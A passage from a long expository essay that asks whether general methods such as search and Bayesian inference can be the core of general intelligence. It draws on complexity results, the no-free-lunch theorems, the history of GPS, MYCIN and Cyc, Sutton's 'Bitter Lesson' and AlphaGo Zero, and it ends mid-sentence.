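Both proofs show only that no fast method works on every network, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as is commonly believed. The networks that people care about may be much easier than the worst ones. In a tree-shaped network, where each variable is directly influenced by at most one other, exact inference takes time roughly proportional to the number of variables.

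The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, is also NP-hard. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, uses it to show that data can determine an answer that is infeasible to compute. The map contains all the information needed to find the shortest route, but the post claims that an exact solution for a couple of hundred cities would take more computation than could be done in the lifespan of the universe.

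Trying every route is impractical even for 200 cities, which allow about $2 \times 10^{372}$ routes. But in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one existed. Their program ruled out enormous groups of routes at once by calculating a minimum length for all the routes in each group. This took more than a century of processor time, spread over many machines, but far less than trying every route would have taken.

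*10 quick takes about AGI* overstates the case when it claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI. It argues that the theory's results mainly describe how fully general solutions behave as problems grow without limit. But modern cryptography relies on problems that are hard in practice as well as in theory, and a theorem about the worst case is at least a reason not to expect one fast method for everything.

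### Three ways to approximate Bayesian inference

Sampling replaces the full sum over combinations with a manageable number of simulated cases. The medical program could simulate patients from its network, keep those whose symptoms match the real patient's, and count how many of them have the disease. With 10,000 matching patients, the typical error is at most half a percentage point, regardless of how many variables there are. But if the real patient has 20 independent findings that each occur in half of all patients, only about one simulated patient in a million matches all of them.

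Markov chain Monte Carlo, a more refined kind of sampling, starts from one combination that fits the evidence and changes it a little at a time, visiting combinations in proportion to their probability. This works only if small changes can lead from any plausible explanation to any other within a reasonable time. If two diseases each explain the symptoms, but every combination in between is extremely improbable, the program may spend the entire run on one disease and never reach the other.

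Variational methods turn inference into optimisation. The designer picks a family of simple distributions, and the program looks for the member $q$ that comes closest to the true posterior. It cannot measure the distance directly, because it doesn't know the posterior, but it can use the identity

$$\log P(E) = \sum_h q(h) \log \frac{P(h, E)}{q(h)} + D\big(q(h)\,\|\,P(h \mid E)\big)$$

where $E$ is the evidence, $h$ runs over the hypotheses, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from the posterior. The left side does not depend on $q$. Raising the first term on the right therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount, and the program can calculate or estimate that term.

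The method assumes that some member of the family is close to the posterior. A common choice treats all variables as independent given the evidence, which reduces $10^{15}$ numbers to 50. Suppose a machine has stopped because exactly one of two parts is broken, and each is equally likely to be the broken one. No distribution that treats the two parts as independent can represent this. The best fit by this measure gives one part, chosen arbitrarily, a 100% probability of being broken.

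Amortised inference does most of the computation in advance. A training program draws hypotheses from the prior, simulates the evidence each would produce, and trains a neural network to compute the posterior directly from the evidence. The trained network then handles each new case in a fraction of a second. This makes sense if there will be many cases and they resemble the simulated ones. The network cannot give a sensible probability to a disease that never appeared in training, and a network of fixed size cannot be accurate on every hard case. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* compares such stored knowledge to the multiplication table, which spares a child from repeatedly adding the same numbers.

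These approximations work well on many problems, and some cognitive scientists have cited them to defend the idea that the brain performs Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian intractability is not an ailment that approximation can cure* (2011), Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij objected that if a model of the mind requires inference over arbitrary networks, approximating the answers is also intractable. Saying that the brain takes samples therefore does not explain how it finishes in time. Without denying that the brain might use such algorithms, they asked modellers to identify restrictions that make inference tractable and to show that the problems people face meet them.

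Sampling is fast when plausible explanations are common or well connected, variational methods are accurate when the posterior has a simple shape, and amortised inference is reliable when new cases resemble old ones. Approximate Bayesian inference takes little compute only on problems that meet one of these conditions.

### No free lunch

A different kind of result seems to rule out general methods altogether, whatever they cost. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready considered search algorithms that try options one by one and see a score for each. There is a finite number of options and of possible scores, and the algorithms never try the same option twice. For any two such algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$, any number of trials $m$, and any list of scores $y_1, \ldots, y_m$,

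$$\sum_f P(y_1, \ldots, y_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(y_1, \ldots, y_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where $f$ runs over every possible way of assigning scores to options. On average over all these problems, no algorithm finds good scores faster than any other. A program that always tries the option it expects to be worst does just as well as one that tries the most promising.

Wolpert had proved a similar theorem for learning a year earlier. Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no labels for seven out of eight objects. Two complete labellings fit what it has seen, one with "yes" for the eighth object and one with "no". If both are equally likely, any guess about the eighth object is right half the time, no matter how clear the pattern in the first seven seemed.

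The theorems are correct, but almost all the problems they average over have no pattern. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to label 1,000 objects with yes or no, and fewer than $2^{900}$ computer programs shorter than 900 bits. So fewer than one labelling in $10^{30}$ has a description more than 100 bits shorter than a plain list of the labels. Gyges replies in *Counting Arguments and AI* that the problems people want to solve are neither random nor unrelated to each other, so techniques that work on one often work on others.

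Wilson (2024), in *How do we build a general intelligence?*, makes this reply quantitative. Suppose a classification rule $h$ has a compressed description of $K(h)$ bits, and a learner tests it on $n$ random examples. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{K(h) \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all rules at once. If the rule compresses to 8,000 bits and there are a million examples, the gap is at most about 5 percentage points with 99% confidence. If the labels are random, a rule that reproduces them needs about one bit per example, and the formula allows a gap of 59 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing useful.

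Wilson argues that a single preference for simplicity can be enough for a wide range of real problems. As evidence, he reports that neural networks designed for images provably generalise well on tables of data, and that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 generates simple sequences with exponentially higher probability than complex ones. Even untrained GPT models favour simple sequences.

This answers the no-free-lunch theorems, but the formula, like the error bound for Solomonoff induction, leaves out the computation needed to find the rule. A problem can have a very simple structure that no known method can exploit. For example, a short program can describe how a standard cipher with a 128-bit key encrypts messages, so a modest number of examples would be enough to single out the right key. But nobody knows a practical way to find that key without trying a large share of the roughly $3 \times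 10^{38}$ possibilities.

### Is it intractable to learn human-like intelligence?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that building human-like or human-level AI is intractable. It concludes that systems built within the next few decades will at best be "decoys" that look human until someone tests them rigorously.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect examples of human behaviour from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each example pairs a situation $s$, described in up to $n$ bits, with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program $A$, within a given size limit, such that

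$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ is the subset people might display in situation $s$. The program only has to beat random choice by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may be tiny. For situations of $n = 1{,}000$ bits, a margin of $1/n^2$ would be one in a million. Her method may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too quickly as $n$ grows.

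The proof starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random strings of bits, each labelled yes or no, and guarantees that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara's work from 2022 implies that telling these cases apart is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it several times on the labelled strings and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. Given the guarantee, a perfect program would exist if and only if the best of these programs beat chance. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist.

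Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that $\mathcal{D}$ changes its meaning. It first stands for human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including one whose labels come from a cipher. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on such labels and then be no use for Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every computable pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

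Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also "prove" that learning to classify these images is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would give the same result even for learning to tell bright images from dark ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability puzzle intractable because satisfiability is intractable in general, when a computer can quickly solve any such puzzle whose conditions each mention at most two variables.

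Van Rooij and colleagues defend their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and a very easy target. Guerzhoy replies that these advantages make her task easier in some respects, but that allowing arbitrary distributions may make it much harder. Her task is therefore not guaranteed to be easier overall than the real one.

Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by arguing that human behaviour includes patterns as hard as any in Perfect-vs-Chance because people can carry out any algorithm. People have limited working memory. When they use pen and paper, their written steps may make the algorithm easier to learn, and code for many of the algorithms may already be in the training data. Some human behaviour is unpredictable, such as the output of someone encrypting messages with a secret key, but another person couldn't predict it either, so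 failing to predict it doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

Gyges's more damaging objection is that the autocorrect on a phone predicts what people mean to type far better than random choice does, which is all that the theorem requires. He also objects that the argument merely counts the roughly $10^{270}$ situations that could arise in a fifteen-minute conversation, almost all of which are nonsense. This misdescribes the theorem, which rests on the link to Perfect-vs-Chance.

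Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that intractability concerns how fast the required computation grows with input size, so success on short, simple inputs is no counterexample. But this also weakens their own conclusion. A theorem about growth doesn't establish the input size at which the computation becomes impractical, so it can't support a forecast about the next few decades. They may still be right that present systems fail rigorous comparisons with people, but only those comparisons can show this.

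The theorem is also about imitating people, but a system could be generally intelligent by either Legg and Hutter's or Chollet's definition without behaving much like a person. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning human-like intelligence is tractable. A proof either way would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and account for the learner's inductive bias, the assumptions that make it favour some solutions before it sees any data. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) considers a wider set of arguments against language models and similarly concludes that even those that can be made formal are far from proofs, usually because cognitive science is not developed enough or because worst-case results ignore the average case.

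### Where usable structure comes from

If no method is efficient on every problem, an efficient method has to exploit structure that its problems share. Sometimes a program can derive this structure from the problem itself. Alpha-beta pruning relies only on the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss, and a planner can obtain a heuristic by solving an easier version of its task. Neither technique requires experience, which counts in favour of general methods. But in chess, even perfect pruning only doubles the depth a program can reach.

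Designers can also build the structure in. Convolutional neural networks, which long dominated image recognition, apply the same small filters at every position in an image, so they don't have to learn to detect an edge separately in each place. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* describes such built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, as a form of knowledge a system starts with. It adds that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, build in fewer assumptions about images, but that there is evidence they develop some of the same structures in training.

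The post concludes that an intelligence without any knowledge could not make rapid discoveries, however clever it was, because it could skip steps only by using what it already knew. It acknowledges that the hardness of problems like the travelling salesman does not prove this, and nobody has a precise account of how many steps a discovery needs. Still, the arithmetic makes it very unlikely that search or Bayes' rule could solve realistic problems given only a goal and a large computer. A compact core of intelligence would have to include an efficient way of finding structure, at least in the kinds of patterns that occur in the real world.

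## If general methods were enough, would general intelligence have come earlier?

Bayes' rule dates from the 18th century, and programmers have written search programs since the 1950s. If either method were enough for general intelligence, one might expect somebody to have built a generally intelligent machine decades ago. Some researchers conclude from the limited success of early AI that the important ingredient must be something else. Whether they are right depends on the resources available to the early programs, and on how likely those programs were to fail even if their designers had the right idea.

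### The General Problem Solver

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program meant to solve problems of any kind. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) gave an early account of it. GPS kept its method separate from its information about any particular problem, so people could give it a new problem by writing a new description.

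GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked the most important difference, and looked in a table for an action that reduces that kind of difference. If the action wasn't possible yet, GPS made removing the obstacle a new goal and applied the same procedure to it.

One problem GPS solved was the Tower of Hanoi. In the three-disk version, the disks start on the left of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and have to end up on the right-hand peg. Only the top disk on a peg can move, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The most important difference from the goal is that the large disk is on the wrong peg. It can't move while the other two are on top of it, and they can't be on the right-hand peg either, so they have to go to the middle. Before the medium disk can go there, the small one has to move to the right-hand peg. That move is possible,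 so GPS makes it. It then moves the medium disk to the middle, the small disk on top of it, and the large disk to the right. Three more moves bring over the other two disks, for a total of seven, the fewest possible.

GPS avoids wrong moves here only because of the information people gave it. For every new problem, they had to describe the possible situations and actions, list the kinds of difference, rank them by importance, and specify which actions reduced which differences. In the Tower of Hanoi, GPS's success depends largely on the ranking. If the small disk were ranked as most important, GPS would put it in place first, then have to move it away again before either of the other disks could reach the right-hand peg.

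In a 1958 speech quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025), Simon predicted that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". But by 1969 GPS had solved only eleven kinds of problem, all of them small, such as simple integrals and the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. Solving one made GPS no better at the next. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell went on to work on the limitations that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. This work led to Soar, which stores the results of its own problem solving as new rules.

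GPS also relied on people to find a good way of describing a problem. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) show how much this matters by asking whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the 62 squares of a checkerboard missing two diagonally opposite corners. A program could try arrangements for a very long time without finding one that works, but someone who thinks of the colours can see why none does. The missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, but every domino covers one of each. Newell and Simon suggest that finding this description may itself be a search through ways of representing the problem. In 1975, hardly anyone had studied how a program could carry out such a search.

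### The turn to knowledge

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon still considered search essential to problem solving, but said that the amount of search a system does is no measure of its intelligence. Chess programs sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon attributed this difference largely to stored knowledge, and estimated that a master recognises about 50,000 patterns on the board. They used the term "weak methods" for techniques such as means-ends analysis, which a system uses when it doesn't know enough to go straight to the answer.

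In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He found that it had not lived up to its promises, and identified the combinatorial explosion as a general cause. Techniques that worked on toy problems became useless on larger ones unless people added detailed knowledge of the subject. His report contributed to deep cuts in British funding for AI.

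Many researchers had already given up on generality for the time being. Early programs often failed in situations their programmers had not anticipated, and a natural explanation was that the programs lacked knowledge. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) describes how some programmers responded by choosing subjects so narrow that they could write down everything relevant. They called these programs expert systems.

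In the 1970s, Stanford researchers developed MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It contained about 500 rules, most of them from interviews with doctors. Under one rule, an organism was probably a streptococcus if it had a certain shape, stained a certain way and grew in chains. A short general procedure combined the rules. To test a possible conclusion, the procedure found the rules that could establish it, used other rules to check their conditions, and prompted the doctor for information when no rule applied. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the Stanford faculty.

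The researchers then removed the medical rules and kept the procedure, which they called EMYCIN. It could not diagnose anything on its own, but with a new set of rules about lung function it became a useful program for interpreting breathing tests. This shows that MYCIN's competence in medicine came from its rules, and that the same method worked for a different subject.

Programs based on Bayes' rule also needed knowledge of their subject. In 1972 Timothy de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds reported on a program that diagnosed patients with acute abdominal pain. It was right in 92% of 304 cases, while the most senior doctor who saw each patient was right in 80%. The program got its probabilities from records of earlier patients. When the team replaced these with doctors' own estimates of how common each symptom was, the program did worse.

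In 1987 Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who had both worked on knowledge-based programs at Stanford, summarised this experience as the knowledge principle. They wrote that a system performs at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use, including concepts, facts, methods and heuristics, and that it also needs very broad knowledge so that in unexpected situations it can fall back on more general facts or draw analogies with distant subjects.

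In 1984, Lenat had started Cyc, a project to supply this knowledge. His staff wrote down common sense in a formal language, including facts so obvious that no encyclopaedia mentions them, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected Cyc to contain enough knowledge after about a decade to learn most of the rest by reading, but that didn't happen. When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of statements, and several companies and government agencies had used it. But people had written much of its core by hand, and it was not generally intelligent.

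Cyc is a problem for the view that enough facts and a general method of inference would produce general intelligence. A general theorem prover was also far too slow to use on such a large collection of facts, so Cyc's developers added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, each fast on one type of question.

### The argument from earlier failure

Here is the argument in its simplest form:

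1. Researchers have known about search and Bayesian inference for decades.
2. They have built many systems that use these methods, and have run them on a wide range of problems.
3. None of these methods made a system generally intelligent.
4. Therefore, search and Bayesian inference are not what those systems were missing.

The conclusion is almost trivially true, because a system that already has a method can't be missing it. But it doesn't show that general methods contribute little to general intelligence, which is what people who make this argument usually want to conclude. EMYCIN had an inference procedure but no medical rules, and MYCIN couldn't have used its medical rules without that procedure.

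The second premise is also weaker for Bayesian inference than for search. Bayes' rule is old, but efficient methods for networks with many variables date mostly from the 1980s, and Markov chain Monte Carlo became a standard tool of statisticians around 1990. Before then, most programs assumed that symptoms were independent given the disease, as the one in Leeds did. Their failures are weak evidence of what more careful inference could do.

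A similar argument applies to methods that a network might learn. Training tends to find whatever reduces errors. If some short algorithm for general problem solving were useful even on a small scale, the small neural networks of the 1990s should have found it and become noticeably better at unfamiliar problems. Instead, they learned one task at a time. A network trained to read handwritten digits could do only that, and TD-Gammon, which learned to play backgammon at close to world-class level, could only play backgammon. So either there is no such algorithm, or it isn't useful on a small scale.

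This version also has a gap, because the networks of the 1990s could have missed a useful general algorithm for reasons unrelated to its merits. A network can learn an algorithm only if its weights can represent it, the training task rewards it, and small adjustments to the weights lead to it. Recurrent networks, which feed their earlier activity back in as input and so have a kind of memory, can in principle represent any algorithm. But in the early 1990s researchers found that the training signal in these networks usually fades within a few dozen steps, which makes longer procedures hard to learn. Digit recognition also doesn't reward planning.

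### Ruthenis and cfoster0 on general planners

In 2023, commenters discussed much of this question under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a forum post by Thane Ruthenis. Ruthenis argued that general intelligence is a binary property. In his view, a generally intelligent mind contains an algorithm that can plan with any concept the mind forms, including entirely new ones, without practicing first. His most persistent critic was the commenter cfoster0.

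cfoster0 divided the possible sources of general intelligence into architecture, algorithms and content. A general architecture needs only some memory and a simple control mechanism, which computers have had for decades and which many animals probably have as well. General algorithms are also old, and cfoster0's list of them includes GPS, AIXI and the Gödel machine. None of them is efficient in general, and switching to them has not improved results nearly as much as other changes have. cfoster0 therefore expected most of the gains to come from better content, which accumulates gradually. In people, on this account, it accumulated through language and culture.

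Ruthenis agreed that the core algorithm is conceptually simple, but drew a different conclusion from the same history. If the algorithm could also work without a huge amount of complicated knowledge, he wrote, the symbolic AI of the last century would have succeeded. cfoster0 had asked what one would expect to see if recurrent networks from around 1995 had already crossed the threshold of generality. Ruthenis answered that programmers would also have found by hand any algorithm simple and efficient enough for those networks to learn, and would be using it everywhere, from calculators to image recognition. He concluded that the algorithm is only useful once a network has a rich world model and many heuristics for it to work with, and that below this threshold the network does better with narrow, specialised algorithms.

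Such a threshold arises for any method that needs many weights to begin with but few more for each task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network needs 1,000 weights for a specialised solution to each task, while a general planner needs 50,000 weights plus 200 per task. With ten tasks, the specialised solutions take 10,000 weights and the planner 52,000. The planner takes fewer weights only when there are more than 62 tasks, so a network that learns only a few tasks saves no weights by using one.

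cfoster0 disputed that the old symbolic AI had failed at all. Programming languages, planning algorithms, proof assistants, computer algebra and constraint solvers all came out of it or belong to the same tradition, and they work well. People stopped thinking of them as AI once they worked. In cfoster0's view, different abilities turned out to benefit from different algorithms, which is not what one would expect if a single algorithm were behind all of them.

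To show what he meant by general intelligence, Ruthenis imagined someone who has forgotten all about tic-tac-toe. Given the rules and an hour to think, this person would easily beat an opponent who moves at random. He attributed this mainly to abstract analysis of the rules, such as working out that the centre square is valuable, and only partly to mental practice games.

This example doesn't show that people have something early AI lacked. Tic-tac-toe has only 255,168 possible games, so a program that knows the rules can search them all and play perfectly without any experience. The AIXI approximation by Veness and colleagues needed long practice only because nobody told it the rules. The search program still can't turn a spoken explanation into a description it can search, or cope with games too large to search in full. Ruthenis could reply that his algorithm provides both abilities, but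 cfoster0 would say that they come from knowledge of language and games.

Planners that get their heuristics from an easier version of the task already do some of this analysis. In the most useful simplification that Geffner describes, no action undoes anything. For instance, if a truck has been to a town, it counts as still being there after it drives on. The planner uses the length of the solution to this easier problem as an estimate for the real one. Ruthenis describes general intelligence as, among other things, a generator of heuristics, and this method is a limited version of one. It has existed since around 2000 and has not led to general intelligence, because somebody still has to describe each problem in a form a planner can read.

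Ruthenis's threshold explains why GPS and the small networks failed, but cfoster0's theory predicts those failures too, so they don't favour Ruthenis's theory. Evidence for his theory over cfoster0's would have to be something like a sudden improvement across many subjects when a system with a rich world model acquires a general planner. Ruthenis eventually suggested that he and cfoster0 could get no further without mathematical models and experiments.

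### Computing power

The early programs may only have needed better hardware. GPS ran on computers that were much slower than today's. An IBM 7090, one of the fastest machines of 1960, could do about 200,000 additions a second. A modern AI chip can do about $10^{15}$ simple operations a second, or about five billion times as many.

In chess this turned out to be largely true. Newell and Simon wrote in 1975 that experience had made brute-force search look much less promising, though they didn't rule it out. In 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining up to 200 million positions a second. It didn't rely on search alone, because its designers had also given it a way to evaluate positions using about 8,000 features. But the prediction that it would need to be about as selective as a grandmaster was wrong.

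Chess has fixed rules that a program can use to simulate every move exactly. Even in chess, a computer five billion times as fast can search only about six moves further if it tries every option, or about 20 if good heuristics narrow each choice to three. A faster computer would not have helped the General Problem Solver (GPS) at all with problems for which nobody has supplied the rules, such as running a business.

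A general learning method could be enough for general intelligence and still not have produced it earlier, because computers were too weak. A 1960s computer could not have trained a large network, however ingenious its programmers were. The lack of computing power is a much weaker defence of the claim that search is enough.

### A more efficient version

Past failures are evidence only against the algorithms that people tried. Perhaps a better one exists that is as short as Bayes' rule but needs far less computation. Ruthenis objects that people would have discovered it by hand. This is somewhat persuasive, because thousands of able researchers have looked for general improvements to search and inference since the 1950s.

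But people can overlook short and useful algorithms for a long time. The method children learn at school for multiplying long numbers takes four times as many steps when the numbers are twice as long. Around 1960, the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better. Within a week of hearing this, Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found one that did. It splits each number in half and gets the result from three smaller multiplications instead of four, then does each of those the same way. For two 1,024-digit numbers, this takes about 59,000 single-digit multiplications instead of just over a million. The trick fits in a few lines, yet nobody seems to have noticed it in thousands of years of arithmetic. It is faster only above a certain length, because for short numbers the extra additions take longer than the saved multiplication would.

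But Karatsuba's method solves one precisely defined problem, while the missing algorithm would have to work on a very wide range of them. Search has also become much more efficient since the 1970s. Modern solvers handle many industrial problems with millions of yes-or-no variables, and Geffner describes how regular competitions have weeded out ideas that sound good but don't work. This progress made solvers better at problems that people had already put into the right form, but it did little to help solvers describe new problems. An undiscovered algorithm for general intelligence would therefore have to differ in kind from the improvements so far, and anyone who hopes for one is no longer claiming that search or Bayes' rule is the core of intelligence.

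### Missing content

Another possibility is that general methods are essential but need a rich body of knowledge to work with. If so, GPS was bound to fail, because it had hardly any knowledge. Ruthenis's threshold is one version of this idea. The knowledge principle is compatible with it, as long as "mainly because of specific knowledge" allows for a procedure that uses the knowledge.

Before large neural networks existed, Cyc came closest to testing this, since it had both an enormous store of facts and a way to reason with them. Its failure is some evidence that the combination isn't enough. Defenders of general methods can reply that Cyc had the wrong kind of content. Its facts were statements in logic, but much of what people know is hard to put into statements, such as what a cat looks like or whether a sentence sounds rude. Trained networks are good at handling this kind of knowledge.

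That reply is reasonable, but it concedes that a general method needs content, and that the right content had to come from a learning procedure because neither general methods nor people writing down facts could supply it. The remaining disagreement is about how much a general method adds to a system that has learned a great deal, and programs like GPS can't help settle it.

### The precedent of backpropagation

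By 2005, researchers had known how to train neural networks with several layers for at least 19 years. They had built many such networks, but none came close to human ability at recognising ordinary photographs. The argument from earlier failure would have implied that this way of training networks was not what image recognition was missing.

The method is backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a network affects the error. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would also work, but a network with 60 million weights would need 60 million runs for every example. Backpropagation works backward from the error through the layers and gets all 60 million numbers in a single pass, which takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying technique in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams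 made it widely known in 1986. In 2012, a network with 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million photographs, won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

Geffner attributes the recent successes of such networks mainly to more computing power and the ability to train deeper networks on more data, and traces the basic ideas to the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers also made smaller improvements, such as to the functions that the units compute. But the general method was the right one, and it had looked mediocre for decades mainly because computing power and data were lacking. Roitblat emphasises an earlier step, the development of backpropagation. People already knew that networks with several layers could solve harder problems than those with one, but they had no practical way to train them before backpropagation. Progress therefore depended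 on finding an efficient version of the method and then waiting for enough computing power.

Backpropagation's late success doesn't show that GPS was simply ahead of its time. People remember backpropagation because it succeeded, and many other methods from the same years never did. Backpropagation also showed clear promise on a small scale. By the late 1990s, banks were using networks trained with it to read cheques, and such networks tended to improve with more data. GPS didn't get better at new problems by solving old ones. Most importantly, backpropagation is a method for acquiring content, so its success is a good precedent for the view that a general learning method is enough, but not for the view that search or Bayes' rule can do without learned content.

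### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave the best-known alternative reading of this history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In his view, the attempts to build human knowledge into machines were what failed. Researchers repeatedly wrote their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which was satisfying and helped at first but eventually held progress back. General methods that used growing computing power overtook this approach. Sutton says this kept happening because the cost of computation fell steadily. A researcher who plans for today's computers will prefer built-in knowledge, but a few years later much more computing power is available.

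He gives four examples. In chess, deep search beat programs based on human understanding of the game, and twenty years later search combined with learning from self-play did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. On this reading, GPS failed because it came too early, and expert systems and Cyc were a detour.

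Sutton's reading fits Cyc well and explains why so many clever hand-built systems are now obsolete, but it doesn't show that content is unimportant. Three of his four examples depend heavily on learning, and a trained speech recogniser contains far more information about speech than any set of hand-written rules did. Sutton writes that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods that let machines find such content themselves. The knowledge principle and the bitter lesson could both be right if skilled performance depends on a great deal of specific knowledge and learning is the only practical way to get it.

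It is also debatable how general the successful methods were. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in the same month that people designed the structure of vision networks specifically for images, and that people collect and label the training data. Roitblat makes the same point about language models. He lists about twenty things that people provide, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the training task and the feedback, and only one that the machine does itself, which is adjusting its parameters. The list is a useful reminder of how much people contribute, but counting items understates the machine's share, because the parameters number in the billions and hold almost all of a model's information about the world.

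Sutton has since been less favourable to today's language models than people who quote the essay might expect. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), he and David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's work on computer Go, argue that imitating human data can take AI only so far, and that future systems will learn mostly from their own experience of acting in the world. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel later that year, Sutton doubted that language models are an example of the bitter lesson, because they depend on human knowledge in the form of text as well as on enormous amounts of computing power. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually, which he said would be another case of the bitter lesson.

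That forecast could turn out to be right. For now, the success of language models is a problem for a strict version of Sutton's thesis, because learning from what people have already written has been so productive. If systems that learn from experience do overtake language models, they will still rely on learned content, but they will have acquired it themselves instead of taking it from people.

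### How much should the failure change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule can show how much depends on these replies. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that general methods are the core of general intelligence, and $E$ the fact that decades of work on them did not produce it. Suppose someone starts out undecided, with a probability of 50% for $H$. If $H$ is false, the failure was practically certain, so

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.5 \times P(E \mid H)}{0.5 \times P(E \mid H) + 0.5 \times 1}$$

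Someone who thinks the early programs were 90% likely to fail even if general methods are the core should lower their probability that general methods are the core only to $0.45/0.95$, or about 47%. Someone who thinks failure was only 30% likely in that case should lower it to $0.15/0.65$, or about 23%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that the failure by itself proves little, because its weight as evidence depends almost entirely on how good a chance the methods had.

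The chance of success may be smaller than it seems. Suppose success required enough computing power, a sufficiently efficient algorithm and the right content, and was certain with all three. If each had an independent 46% chance of being in place, the chance of success was about 10%, which gives the 90% figure for failure. For the chance of failure to be only 30%, each would have needed about an 89% chance of being in place, which is hard to believe for the computers and knowledge bases of the 1960s and 1970s.

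The number of failed programs doesn't add much evidence either, because the attempts were not independent. If they all failed because computers were too slow, ten failures are hardly more informative than one. If ten attempts had been independent and each 90% likely to fail, the probability of all ten failing would be about 35%, and the probability of $H$ would fall to about 26%.

How likely failure was also depends on the exact claim about general methods. The record is very strong evidence against the claim that search or Bayes' rule, given a goal and any computer people have actually had, would become generally intelligent without further knowledge. Researchers tried this on many kinds of problem, and whenever they moved beyond small problems they had to add heuristics, better descriptions or data. The record doesn't refute the same claim about unlimited computing power, since no experiment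 has tested it, and AIXI supports it.

If general methods are instead the core of a mind that also needs a great deal of knowledge, GPS was almost certain to fail, so its failure is only very weak evidence against this view. Cyc should lower the probability of this view somewhat, though less for someone who thinks that learned content is very different from written facts. There is also little evidence here against the idea that training produces a general method inside a network, because the networks of the 1990s were small, hard to train on long procedures, and trained only on narrow tasks. If Bayes' rule merely describes how good reasoners' beliefs change, the performance of programs that calculate with it is not evidence for or against that claim.

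## How much does explicit search add to a system that has learned?

Board-game programs offer a more direct test of how much search adds to a trained system than the failures of early AI do. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, combines a trained neural network with a tree search that programmers wrote. Researchers can switch off the search and measure how much worse the program plays.

### How AlphaGo Zero searches

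In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A typical position allows about 250 moves, so examining every sequence is even less practical than in chess. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how AlphaGo Zero learned the game from its rules, without any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a policy, which gives each move a probability, and a value, which estimates the current player's chance of winning. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used a separate network for each.

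The program uses these outputs in a Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search that also did the planning in the AIXI approximation by Veness and colleagues. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. To decide where to add the next position, it starts from the current one and moves down the tree, always taking the move $a$ with the highest total

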